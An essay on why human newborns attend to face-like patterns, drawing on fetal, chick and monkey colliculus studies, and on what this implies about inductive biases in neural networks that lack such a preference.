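# Innate attention to faces and whether learning systems without it form the same concepts

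## Inductive biases and how an infant or a network learns to see

Human newborns turn towards faces with almost no experience of them. *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults* notes that, very early in life, infants prefer a few dots arranged like eyes and a mouth to the same dots upside down. An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network's outputs are useful. The network processes whatever images its trainers supply and does not seek out faces, yet it can learn to tell faces from other things, as infants do. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers want to know what the early preference contributes, and whether a learner without it forms the same concept of a face.

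### Why every learner needs a bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some conclusions over others that fit its data equally well. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave a counting argument that learners need such biases to generalise.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example small enough to work through. A learner has to find a rule that takes each whole number from 0 to 18 to some number in the same range. It sees three cases: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Where does 0 go? Almost anyone would say 0. But each of the 16 unseen numbers could go to any of 19 values, so 19^16 rules (about 288 quintillion) agree with the three cases, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. One of these rules is

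x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping the remainder after division by 19.

The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the rule fits everything the learner has seen, and it maps 0 to 9. A learner that considered all the rules that still fit equally likely would do no better than chance on 0, or on the last number after seeing the other eighteen. The same argument applies if the numbers are replaced with pictures and the answers with "face" or "not a face". However many labelled pictures the learner has seen, the next picture is a face in half of the labellings that fit them.

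Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies if the learner, or its ancestors, got the bias from experience with earlier problems. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population is born computing one fixed rule, and each day's test kills every creature that fails to return the number it was given. If the original population held every rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive tests on 4, 8 and 11 do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection can strengthen an existing bias, but it can't create one if every rule starts out equally common. In real biology, they point out, the start was never even, because simple circuits turn up more often than complicated ones.

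This doesn't mean that each problem needs its own built-in bias. The "no free lunch" theorems behind the counting argument treat all possible worlds as equally likely. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) objects that real-world data are highly compressible (a short description can reproduce them), while almost all data in the theorems' imagined worlds are not. A general bias towards simple structure could therefore work for a very wide range of problems. The infant and the network must each have some inductive bias, but the theorems don't settle whether either needs one specific to faces.

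### Where a bias can sit

The most familiar source of inductive bias in a network is its architecture, the way its units connect. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can detect a pattern in the middle that it learned in one corner. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, note that such networks learn to classify images from less data than networks without that constraint.

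A bias can also be part of the learning rule or the objective, the quantity that learning is meant to reduce. For instance, objects tend to persist from one moment to the next, and *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) describes how a designer can build that fact in by penalising a network whose internal activity changes abruptly over time.

Starting weights are a less obvious source of inductive bias. Bencomo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with specially prepared starting weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary starting weights needed about 20,000. The weights were prepared by meta-learning, in which the network trains on many related tasks while an outer procedure searches for starting weights that let it learn the next task quickly. Bencomo and colleagues themselves meta-trained 430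 models across four architectures. In one task, the networks had to learn a rule about the colour, shape, size and pattern of simple objects from five examples. With random starting weights and 200 training steps, they got between 64% and 73% of cases right, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects were presented as pictures or as strings of bits. With meta-learned settings, they got between 82% and 86% right after a single step, and most of the difference between architectures disappeared. All the architectures did badly on problems very different from those they had trained on.

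The same bias can be in quite different places, so a learner's behaviour doesn't reveal where its bias is. A bias may not even show in behaviour until learning starts. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) reports simulations that alternate evolution and learning on the same weights. The evolved structure was undetectable in the networks' baseline performance but sped up their learning by an order of magnitude. The newborn's preference for faces is unusually convenient for researchers because it is visible from the start.

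A bias could also act through reward. A circuit could deliver a reward signal whenever something roughly face-like appeared, and the rest of the brain would then learn whatever keeps the signal coming.

An attentional bias is an inductive bias that acts on the learner's input. Suppose two infants with identical brains lie in the same room, but one looks mostly at faces and the other mostly at the ceiling lights. By the end of the week, their visual systems will have had different training data. By influencing what the learner looks at or listens to, an attentional bias can affect learning without changing the architecture, objective or starting weights of the part that learns.

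Bencomo and colleagues define inductive biases as the factors other than the data that influence what a network learns, but an attentional bias works entirely through the data. Whether it fits the definition depends on which learner is meant. The tendency to look at faces is a bias of the infant as a whole, but for the part of the brain that receives the resulting images, it is a property of the data. In *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020) treat the whole infant as the learner. They count a bias as part of the learning mechanism and knowledge as something fed into it, and they describe the newborn's preference as a general pull towards top-heavy patterns, which an infant can have without knowing anything about faces.

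*Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* suggests that a crude face detector could simply respond to two dots above a horizontal line. It proposes that the brain might use the detector's output to steer a learning network's inputs towards faces, to provide a local reward, or to train a simple classifier directly. Only the first use is an attentional bias in the strict sense. The proposal is a conjecture about the brain, and researchers can't tell only from where an infant looks whether the other two uses also occur.

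### Learning without labels

Much of the early success of neural networks came from supervised learning, in which every training image has a label such as "giraffe". Infants can't be learning to see mainly in this way. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares a child with a system that learned to answer questions about images from more than ten million labelled examples. To collect as many, the child would have to ask a question every second for about a year.

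In self-supervised learning, the labels come from the data themselves. Uelwer, Robine and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, describe two steps, which are to invent a target for each unlabelled image and then train the network to produce that target. For example, a programmer can rotate each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network work out which rotation was used. Other methods cut the picture into nine tiles, shuffle them and have the network work out how they were shuffled, or hide as much as three quarters of the image and have the network fill in the rest. The answers matter only because the network has to learn a good deal about how the world looks to get them right, such as which way up dogs stand or what tends to be next to a wheel, and that knowledge carries over to other tasks.

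A brain or network carries over its representation to later tasks, meaning the pattern of activity by which it encodes an input. In a network, the representation is a list of numbers, usually much shorter than the list of input pixels. A good representation keeps the information useful for later tasks and drops the rest, so two photographs of the same person in different light can produce similar lists even though few of their pixels match.

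Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, tested this on input close to an infant's own. They trained networks, without labels, on about 200 hours of video recorded at intervals over two years by a camera on one child's head. Averaged over nine tests of recognising and locating things, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a comparable network trained on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs. An untrained network reached 19% on the same measure. Orhan and Lake identify two weaker, generic biases that the networks still had. They build large features out of smaller ones, and they treat a pattern alike wherever it falls in the image. Nothing in the design referred to faces, people or objects.

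### Two jobs in the brain

In human adults, several patches of cortex, the outer sheet of the brain, are face-selective, meaning they respond more strongly to faces than to other kinds of thing. A single unit in an artificial network can also be face-selective. Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, list the main regions: the occipital and fusiform face areas, which researchers link to perceiving faces, and the superior temporal sulcus and medial prefrontal cortex, which have more to do with the social meaning of faces. A stronger response doesn't by itself prove that a region contributes to face perception, but there is some direct evidence. In *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, the experimenters passed current through electrodes in one patient's fusiform face area. Stimulating one site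 made faces look distorted to him, including his own in a mirror. Stimulating two other face-selective sites about a centimetre away had no effect.

Detecting a face is a different task from recognising whose it is. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that turns the eyes and head towards things, seems to handle detection. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) recorded from 222 collicular neurons in two adult macaques viewing faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects. The neurons responded preferentially to faces within 50 milliseconds, whereas face-selective cortex typically takes 80 to 100. The researchers propose that the colliculus detects a probable face at the edge of vision and directs the eyes to it, and the cortex then identifies whose face it is.

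The division is less clean than that, because the fast detector depends on early visual cortex for its input, at least in adult monkeys. When Yu and colleagues silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the colliculus neurons almost stopped responding to images of any kind. Recordings from adults can't show whether newborns use the same route.

### Learning from scratch is not a blank slate

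Steven Byrnes, who writes on the safety of brain-like AI, proposes a more radical version of this division. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he uses the phrase for any system whose outputs are useless until it has learned something, such as a new flash drive or a neural network with random starting weights. He hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the whole cortex, starts this way, while the brainstem (which contains the colliculus) and the hypothalamus work from birth.

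In Byrnes's account, a cortex that learns from scratch still has innate rules for changing its connections, an innate large-scale wiring plan, and innate settings for how fast each part learns and at what age. He therefore denies that it is a blank slate on which experience writes everything. He would still say the cortex learns from scratch if 50,000 patches of it each had a wildly different learning rule. Learning from scratch is compatible with any amount of inductive bias, and excludes only a cortex that gives useful answers before it has learned any. The learning also doesn't have to be about the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge a good song but does not specify how to sing one. The bird learns by trial and error to sing a song that its genes had already determined.

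If Byrnes is right, the newborn's turn towards a face must come from outside the cortex, unless the infant learned something relevant in the womb. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, a brain-imaging study of more than 100 infants, found that high-level visual cortex already sorts what infants see into categories at that age. This limits how slow the learning can be, but it doesn't show that the categories were there at birth. Two months gives an infant a lot of experience to learn from (Byrnes puts the waking experience of a three-month-old at four million seconds), and the study concludes that a system could learn the features behind those categories from the statistics of visual input. Byrnes says he isn't sure how widely neuroscientists share his view. Zador puts more weight on innate circuitry, which he thinks may provide a scaffold for face processing,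 with experience supplying the particular faces.

### Faster, or different?

A bias toward faces could speed up an infant's learning, change what the infant finally learns, or both. A single early test can't distinguish these effects. If an infant with the bias outperforms a learner without it at three months, the other learner may later learn the same things, or it may never do so.

Zador draws a similar distinction for whole species. In one scenario, a species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a rival starts at 50% and takes a month to reach the same adult level. The two differ only in how long they take to reach that level, but the delay may be enough to drive the rival extinct. In his other scenario, the species that learns more ends up performing better than the one born close to its adult level.

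Experiments that count training examples, like the comparison of 100 with 20,000, mostly measure how fast a system learns. Networks trained on a child's video provide more evidence about what a system eventually learns. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, asked how much of infants' early knowledge generic learning could explain and how much needs more substantial innate biases. A network that succeeds shows that the knowledge can be learned from the input, but not necessarily how long an infant would take to learn it.

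Learners with and without an innate bias toward faces could plausibly end up with the same concepts or different ones. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* argues that some things matter a great deal to an animal but leave only a faint statistical trace in what it sees, so a learner that only models its input will miss them. Faces may be an exception. If they stand out clearly enough from everything else, "face" could be a natural abstraction, a summary that many different learners would reach because of how the world is structured, and the innate bias would do little more than speed up learning.

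In an animal, the speed of learning can also affect what is eventually learned. Byrnes notes that the settings of a learning system can change as the brain develops, so that some things are learnable only during a sensitive period. A slow learner may not finish before that period ends, leaving a permanent gap in what it knows. A network has no such deadline unless its trainers impose one. Networks are therefore useful for studying what a learner without the bias would eventually learn, but they are a poor guide to what an infant without it would learn in time.

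## What newborns prefer to look at

Researchers infer what newborns prefer from where they look. In a tracking experiment, the experimenter moves a pattern slowly across the infant's view and measures how well the infant follows it with its eyes and head. In a preferential-looking experiment, the infant sees two pictures, and the researchers record which one the infant turns to more often and looks at longer. A "preference" is a difference on one of these measures and doesn't imply that the infant knows what the picture shows.

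Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) note in *Face detection mechanisms* that the earliest recorded preferences come from infants only a few minutes old. In 1975, Goren and colleagues showed such infants a moving schematic face and versions of it with moderately or severely scrambled features, all symmetrical and equally bright overall. The newborns followed the properly arranged face best. Johnson and colleagues got the same result in 1991 with faces drawn at several levels of detail. They compared these with versions whose inner features were upside down within the outline or in unnatural but symmetrical positions. Infants attracted only by symmetry, brightness or the number of features would have followed the altered faces just as well, so the arrangement must matter.

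Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, list a dozen later newborn experiments with similar results and add a control of their own. They paired a photograph of a face with visual noise that had the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Newborns turned to the face more often and looked at it longer. In one of the listed experiments, newborns preferred a schematic face even to patterns designed to be as visible to them as possible.

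A weakness of these experiments is that most of the infants had several hours of visual experience before the test, and some had days. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by testing fetuses and animals that have never seen a face.

### Light through the uterine wall

Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017), in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli*, projected three dots of light through the mother's abdomen to 39 fetuses in the last third of pregnancy. The dots formed a triangle, with either two dots above one (the face-like pattern) or one above two (the inverted pattern). The experimenter started the light at the side of the fetus's face and moved it away across the abdomen for about five seconds, five times for each pattern. Coders who didn't know which pattern was showing counted head turns on the ultrasound recordings. Turns towards the light minus turns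 away averaged 0.77 for the face-like pattern and 0.08 for the inverted one.

Reid and colleagues concluded that the preference doesn't depend on experience after birth, although they allowed that patterned light in the womb might trigger it. They later published two corrections, neither of which changed the direction of the result. The first replaced averages that were wrong because of a tabulation error, and the second disclosed that the team had excluded two corrupted recordings.

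Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, identified problems with the study's method and analysis, and The Daily Beast's *The Viral 'Fetuses Recognize Faces' Theory Is Wrong* summarises the main ones. The light may have been too dim for fetuses whose mothers had thicker tissue, and the dots may have blurred together before reaching the fetus. Nobody had checked whether the fetuses' eyes were open. When Scheel's team counted fetuses rather than head turns, only 21 of the 39 had turned towards the face-like pattern more than towards the inverted one.

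Reid's team defended its conclusions in *Correspondence* and said that the best test would be replication by another laboratory. The team also argued that even a blob can be top-heavy, with more in its upper half than its lower half, and that top-heaviness seems to be what attracts newborns. With this argument, the team may still be able to claim that fetuses can tell the two patterns apart, but it has to give up most of its claim that they were responding to a face.

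Ronga, Poles and colleagues (2025) then ran a similar experiment in Turin, reported in *At First Sight*. They counted movements of the eye's lens instead of head turns, partly because a fetus late in pregnancy has little room to turn its head. They recruited 60 women, 20 each at about 26, 31 and 37 weeks. At 37 weeks, the 17 fetuses with usable recordings moved their eyes on 66% of trials with the face-like pattern and 52% of trials with the inverted one. In the comparison across ages, which had only eight or nine fetuses in each group, the figures were 52% and 36%, and the gap did not differ significantly between ages. The paper reports an effect size of 1.95 for the 37-week experiment, but its t statistic of 3.26 from 17 fetuses corresponds to about 0.8.

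In the fetal experiment, the researchers found more eye movement when the face-like pattern was present. They counted a lens movement in any direction, because they moved the light by hand and could not match its position to the fetus's gaze. The experiment therefore could not support the claim in Hedrih's (2025) PsyPost news article, *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns*, that the fetuses moved their eyes towards the face-like lights. More eye movement is also weaker evidence of a preference than a newborn's gaze settling on one of two pictures. The person moving the light knew which pattern it showed, although the coders did not.

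The blurring problem applies here too. Reid and colleagues estimated the width of a spot of light that has passed through tissue as

width = 2 × thickness × tan(arccos g),

where g describes how strongly the tissue scatters light forwards. For fat, g is about 0.98, so a point of light spreads to about 12 mm after crossing 30 mm of tissue. The dots in the Turin device were 15 mm apart. By this formula, they would begin to merge at a thickness of about 37 mm, and the mothers' tissue ranged from 13 to 68 mm. Some of the fetuses probably saw three separate dots and others a smear, if they saw anything.

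The result at 26 weeks is particularly hard to interpret. Donovan, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Fetal eye movements in response to a visual stimulus*, put the start of directed vision at 31 weeks, and only if there is enough light. Leov (2024), in the thesis *A Light in the Dark*, calls vision the least understood of the fetal senses. The Turin team's only control was the inverted pattern, and the researchers acknowledge in *At First Sight*, a later International Congress of Infant Studies article about the work, that they did not test top-heavy patterns that don't resemble faces. The fetal studies make it more plausible that the newborn preference needs no practice with faces, but they provide very little evidence about what the preference is for.

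### What attracts the newborn

Researchers have proposed at least five properties of a face that newborns might be responding to: its geometry, top-heaviness, dark features on a lighter background, eyes, and familiarity.

John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed the geometric account, in which newborns have an innate detector, Conspec, tuned to roughly three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval background. The usual test compares a face-like pattern with the same pattern upside down, and newborns prefer the upright one. But turning the pattern upside down also puts two of the three blobs in the lower half, so the test can't distinguish a preference for faces from a preference for patterns with more in the upper half.

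Simion and Di Giorgio (2015), in *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, review experiments, many from their own laboratory, that separate a preference for faces from a preference for patterns with more elements at the top. Newborns preferred top-heavy geometric patterns to the same patterns upside down, even when the patterns looked nothing like faces. They also preferred three blobs scattered at random in the upper half of an outline to three blobs arranged as a face. In photographs, they preferred a scrambled face with more of its features near the top to an intact one. These preferences for the less face-like image are hard to explain if newborns have a detector built for faces.

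The same laboratory found that newborns looked longer at triangles and trapezoids that were what it calls congruent, meaning that the wider part of the outline contained more of the features. A face is congruent because it has two eyes across the broad part and a mouth below. *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* argues that several general preferences of this kind could add up to an apparent preference for faces.

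Other evidence suggests that top-heaviness doesn't fully explain newborns' preference for faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara cite scalp recordings of brain activity in infants one to four days old, which showed a response to the face-like pattern but no general bias towards top-heavy ones. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) also reports that newborns follow a moving face-like pattern better than a top-heavy one. These results may be consistent with those from the scrambled photographs, since brain responses, tracking and looking time could each be sensitive to different things, but neither side can treat a single measure as the newborn preference.

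The contrast account starts from the fact that light usually comes from above, which makes the eyes and mouth darker than the skin around them. Farroni and colleagues (2005) compared upright and inverted schematic faces in normal contrast and then in reversed contrast, with light features on a dark background. Newborns preferred the upright face only when the contrast was normal. With photographs, the preference also depended on normal contrast or on light from above. If only top-heaviness mattered, reversing the contrast should have made no difference.

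Simion and Di Giorgio reply that a failure to find a preference is weak evidence. Viewers more readily see dark regions as objects and light ones as background, so a newborn may have trouble making out a pattern in reversed contrast. They propose checking whether the reversal also disrupts preferences among patterns unrelated to faces. The fetal studies are a further problem for the contrast account, because their stimuli were bright dots against a dark surround. Reid and colleagues cite a computer model of fetal vision in which white dots on black gave the largest response. If both sets of results are right, either the preference changes around birth or the fetus and the newborn are responding to different things.

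Newborns look longer at faces with open eyes than at faces with closed eyes, and longer at faces looking straight at them than at faces looking away. They might be attracted by the contrast between the white and the iris, which is unusually strong in human eyes. To test this, experimenters put human eyes into a photograph of a monkey's face and paired it with the original. Newborns showed no preference. They also showed no preference between a human face and a monkey's face with similar contrast and detail. Simion and Di Giorgio caution that the open-eye and direct-gaze experiments did not match the pictures for contrast and detail, so newborns may have been responding to the extra contrast. Eyes can't be essential, since newborns also respond to patterns whose "eyes" are plain blobs.

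The remaining factor is familiarity, and newborns learn about faces quickly. Reynolds and Roth (2018), in *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, describe infants about 45 hours old who preferred their mother's face to a stranger's after an average of four hours with her. In another set of experiments, only infants who had heard their mother speak since birth preferred her face, so hearing her voice seems to help infants learn her face.

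Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026), in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation*, tested familiarity against the other accounts. They showed White infants two to five days old pairs of photographs, one of an adult's face and one of a newborn's. A baby in a maternity ward sees mostly adults, so a preference based on familiarity should favour the adult. The 21 infants who saw upright White faces preferred the adults by 0.95 standard deviations, a large effect. Another 22 infants who saw Chinese faces and 23 others who saw the White faces upside down showed no such preference. If adult faces attract newborns because of their eyes or their structure, the infants should have preferred the Chinese adults too.

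This is good evidence that a few days of experience already affect where newborns look. But both pictures in each pair were faces, so the experiment can't explain why newborns prefer a face to a scrambled face. Two of its three tests also found no preference, and the groups were fairly small. The experiment also fits awkwardly with earlier work, reviewed by Simion and Di Giorgio, in which newborns had no preference between faces of their own and other ethnic groups. Familiarity probably adds to an earlier bias, because it can't easily explain a preference within minutes of birth and can't explain the behaviour of chicks at all.

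### Chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face

A domestic chick can walk soon after hatching, and an experimenter can control everything it sees before the test. Rosa Salva and colleagues gave chicks the same test they gave human newborns, using the same photograph of a human face and the same matched noise image. With one picture at each end of a runway, the chicks went to the face first more often and stayed closer to it.

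Chicks' preference isn't specific to hens, which may explain why they also respond to human faces. In experiments from the 1980s, chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box, but a stuffed duck or polecat attracted them just as much as the fowl. They were evidently responding to the head. A fowl's head on a rotating box attracted them as much as the entire bird, and so did a bird that the experimenters had taken apart and reassembled wrongly, as long as the head was visible. A box covered with scrambled pieces of the pelt attracted them less than the intact bird.

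Experiments with schematic patterns give clearer evidence in chicks than in infants. Chicks approach the face-like pattern even when the other pattern has more features in its upper half, which is evidence against top-heaviness as the explanation. Reversing the contrast removes their preference, as it did in Farroni's newborns. So a visual system can favour something close to face geometry without having learned it from faces. This doesn't show that the human visual system does the same, and the newborns who chose randomly scattered blobs over a face are a reason to doubt it.

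An unlearned preference may still depend on experience to appear. In one study, the chicks' preference for the stuffed fowl emerged two to five hours after some general stimulation, such as handling, running about or hearing a hen's calls. This stimulation seems to have triggered the preference, although it didn't teach the chicks what a head looks like.

The obvious explanation for this bias in chicks and infants is that it helps them find and bond with whoever looks after them. In 2015, Versace and Vallortigara suggested testing that idea on tortoises, which get no parental care after hatching. Versace and colleagues later did so, and Kobylkov and Vallortigara report that hatchling tortoises with no experience of faces also preferred face-like patterns. The bias must therefore have some other use, at least in tortoises. Kobylkov and Vallortigara point out that a face can belong to a predator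 as well as a companion, and they think face detection may be an ancestral trait of vertebrates.

### The first months

The newborn preference for faces weakens before it develops into the adult one. In 1991, Johnson and colleagues reported a decline in tracking, and *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* finds that most experiments with still pictures show no preference between one and three months. The preference is consistent again from about three and a half months until at least eleven months. Some of this dip may be an artefact, because infants at this age vary a lot in alertness, which can hide a real preference. One experiment that showed two-month-olds each picture for at least 40 seconds did find a preference.

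The preference for faces that later returns differs from the one present at birth. Newborns prefer a top-heavy scrambled face, with more features in its upper half, to a real face, but three-month-olds prefer the real face. Three-month-olds also no longer prefer top-heavy geometric patterns, and they prefer human faces to monkey faces, which newborns do not. Their preferences reflect the people around them. Infants of three to four months usually prefer women's faces to men's, but Reynolds and Roth describe infants raised mainly by men who preferred men's faces.

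Belteki, Hessels and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 1,585 infants aged four to seven months who were shown faces alongside other items. Faces got more first looks, more fixations and more total looking time at every age, and this later preference grew strongly until six months. We can learn little about the innate bias from experiments on five-month-olds, because their looking behaviour already reflects months of learning about faces.

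### Other early preferences

Faces are one of several things that attract newborns. If an experimenter attaches lights to an animal's joints and films it walking in the dark, adults see the moving dots as an animal. Newborns look longer at such dots than at the same figure rotating rigidly, and newly hatched chicks approach them. As with faces, the chicks don't favor their own species, and they like a walking cat as much as a walking hen. Both chicks and human newborns also prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves only after something hits it. Versace and Vallortigara suggest that all these preferences might belong to one system for detecting animate things.

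Newborns also prefer their mother's voice to a stranger's and her native language to other languages. Infants tend to listen longer to infant-directed speech, the slow, high-pitched, exaggerated speech that adults use with babies, than to ordinary adult speech. But a fetus hears its mother for months before birth, so a newborn's preference for speech could easily be learned. Reynolds and Roth note that newborns can detect a change of emotion in speech in their mother's language but show no sign of doing so in other languages, as one would expect if they had learned from what they heard before birth. Speech is therefore a worse test of innate bias than faces, which a fetus has no comparable experience with.

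### How specific the bias is

Experimenters can easily draw things that newborns like as much as a face, or more. Newborns prefer a top-heavy scrambled face to a real one and show no preference between human and monkey faces, so their bias is not strictly specific to faces. But very few things in a nursery other than faces are symmetrical, moving, lit from above and marked with two dark patches over a third. Simion and Di Giorgio consider it unsettled whether newborns have a specific face detector, but they think general preferences seem to be enough to make newborns look at faces often. Rosa Salva and colleagues, who favour a detector, describe the bias as "domain-relevant", meaning that other things in the natural environment don't attract attention in the same way. Both descriptions fit a bias that mostly leads newborns to faces in practice, even though artificial images can easily trigger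 it.

The remaining disagreement is whether evolution shaped the bias for faces or the bias is a side effect of an immature visual system. Kobylkov and Vallortigara make a good point against the side-effect view. No single general property has reproduced all the results, so a defender of that view has to combine top-heaviness, contrast, symmetry and the shape of the outline. The more of these preferences a newborn needs, and the better they pick out faces together, the more they resemble a crude face detector.

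## How a face preference can exist before faces have been learned

Newborns behave as if they have a crude face detector, but where they look can't show how it arose. Genes might lay down a circuit tuned to faces. The visual system might train itself before birth on patterns the brain produces, or infants might learn what a face looks like in the minutes between birth and the first test. Researchers have worked out each possibility in some detail, and all three predict that newborns will look at faces.

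### Conspec and Conlern

Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, set out to explain a gap in infants' preference for faces. In their laboratory's experiments, 24 newborns with an average age of 37 minutes turned their eyes 48 degrees to follow a schematic face, 40 degrees to follow a scrambled one and 21 degrees to follow a blank outline. Five-week-olds who saw similar pictures on a screen looked at all of them for about the same time, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. Gradual learning doesn't easily explain a preference that is present at birth, absent at one month and present again at two.

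The newborns and the older infants had taken different tests, however, and following a moving picture might be the more sensitive one. The researchers sat older infants in a slowly rotating chair, so that they had to turn their eyes and head to keep a picture in view, much as the newborns had. Two-month-olds should have followed the face furthest if this test was more sensitive or if a single mechanism had faded and recovered, but not if the newborns' mechanism had faded while a different one took over. The tracking preference declined with age, and Morton and Johnson concluded that there were two mechanisms.

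The newborn mechanism is Conspec, the three-blob detector, which turns the infant towards anything that fits the three-blob pattern. The other mechanism, Conlern, learns from whatever the infant then looks at. At about two months, it starts to influence where the infant looks. In this theory, Conspec is in the superior colliculus and the structures connected to it, and Conlern is in the cortex.

The idea came from research on imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to a conspicuous moving object. *The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) describes experiments on chicks with damage to the forebrain region that learns what the object looks like. Chicks that had imprinted on a red box lost most of their preference for it, but chicks that had imprinted on a stuffed hen lost only a little. The damage also left intact the unlearned attraction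 to hen-like heads. A chick therefore seems to have one system that turns it towards hens and another that learns about whatever it is facing. Johnson and colleagues think the evidence fits an arrangement in which the first system acts only as an attentional bias, which is simpler than one in which it also filters what reaches the second. The chick turns towards hen-like things and its mother is nearby, so most of what it learns is about her.

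Infants learn about faces earlier than the human version of the theory predicts. Newborns prefer their mother's face, so a learning system must already influence where they look, weeks before Conlern is supposed to. Bednar and Miikkulainen (2003), in *Learning Innate Face Preferences*, argue that if both systems work or learn from birth, there is no obvious need for two.

A newborn might also prefer faces without having any template. Bednar and Miikkulainen discuss a model by Acerra and colleagues in which a fixed set of edge filters responded slightly more to an upright schematic face than to an inverted one. The inverted drawing had only the features inside the outline turned upside down, which made the spacing between features and outline less regular, and the filters were responding to that spacing. Bednar and Miikkulainen doubt that this would work for real faces, where hair changes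 the outline, or for the 1991 drawings, which were spaced differently.

### Recordings from the superior colliculus

If Conspec is in the superior colliculus, neurons there should respond quickly to the arrangement of a face. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons, and 216 responded to pictures. These responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Blurring the pictures made no difference, as expected if the detector uses only coarse detail.

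In *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection Is Embedded in the Monkey Superior Colliculus*, Le and colleagues (2020) tested whether the arrangement of facial features matters by showing two adult monkeys line drawings with the eyes, eyebrows and mouth either in place or scattered inside the outline. Neurons in the superior colliculus responded more strongly when the features were in place, and the combined activity of those covering the centre of vision distinguished the two kinds of drawing within about 50 milliseconds.

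The researchers interpret this as a face template, but the neurons responded strongly to upside-down faces as well as upright ones, and to light features on a dark background as well as dark features on a light one. Newborns, by contrast, prefer upright faces, and in Farroni's experiments they did so only when the features were dark. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think it may be premature to call such responses face-specific. The monkeys had also practised telling these drawings apart before the recordings began, so training could have shaped the responses.

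Yu and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Neuron* in 2024, used photographs instead, and matched the faces and the other categories for contrast, size and fineness of detail. The neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appeared. By 60 milliseconds, about half of them distinguished between categories, and almost all of these responded most to faces. After 110 milliseconds, nearly 80% distinguished between categories, but by then some responded most to faces, some to fruit and some to manufactured objects. (NIH (2024), the US health research agency where the team works, announced that more than half the neurons favoured faces within 40 milliseconds, which is earlier than the preprint's figures suggest.)

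The team injected a drug called muscimol to silence the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. The monkeys then failed to look at targets in the affected part of their view 90% of the time, up from 13%. Neurons in the colliculus still fired normally when there was nothing to see, so the drug had not simply made them less active.

The loss of their responses to pictures was unexpected, because the eye also sends fibres straight to the colliculus. Muscimol doesn't affect fibres that pass by the injection site, so a face signal travelling along this direct path should have survived. Nobody knows of any fibres running from the geniculate to the colliculus in primates, so the most likely route is from the geniculate through the primary visual cortex (V1) to the colliculus.

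Yu and colleagues tested whether V1 could supply such a signal by modeling it with simple filters, each responding to edges of one size and angle in one place. A classifier using only the filters' output could tell faces from other things about 80% of the time, roughly as well as one using the colliculus's early activity. A similar model of the geniculate did much worse.

Some evidence still favours a route that bypasses V1. Le and colleagues cite a patient with damage to the visual cortex who could distinguish normal faces from rearranged ones without being aware of seeing them.

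The route may also be different in newborns, because the adult monkeys had looked at faces for years and visual cortex matures with visual experience. In a newborn, the direct fibres might carry the face signal that later comes through V1, or V1 might already be mature enough to provide it. The newborn colliculus also might not respond to faces yet. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who didn't take part in the study, told The Transmitter that the same result in newborn monkeys would settle the debate (*Newly found circuit through visual cortex powers first look at faces*).

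Even that result would leave part of the question open, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures how much weight to give each filter, whereas a newborn's brain would need suitable weights already. The early activity in the colliculus was also poor at separating upright faces from inverted ones, with 59% accuracy where guessing would give 50%. Much of the newborn evidence rests on that comparison.

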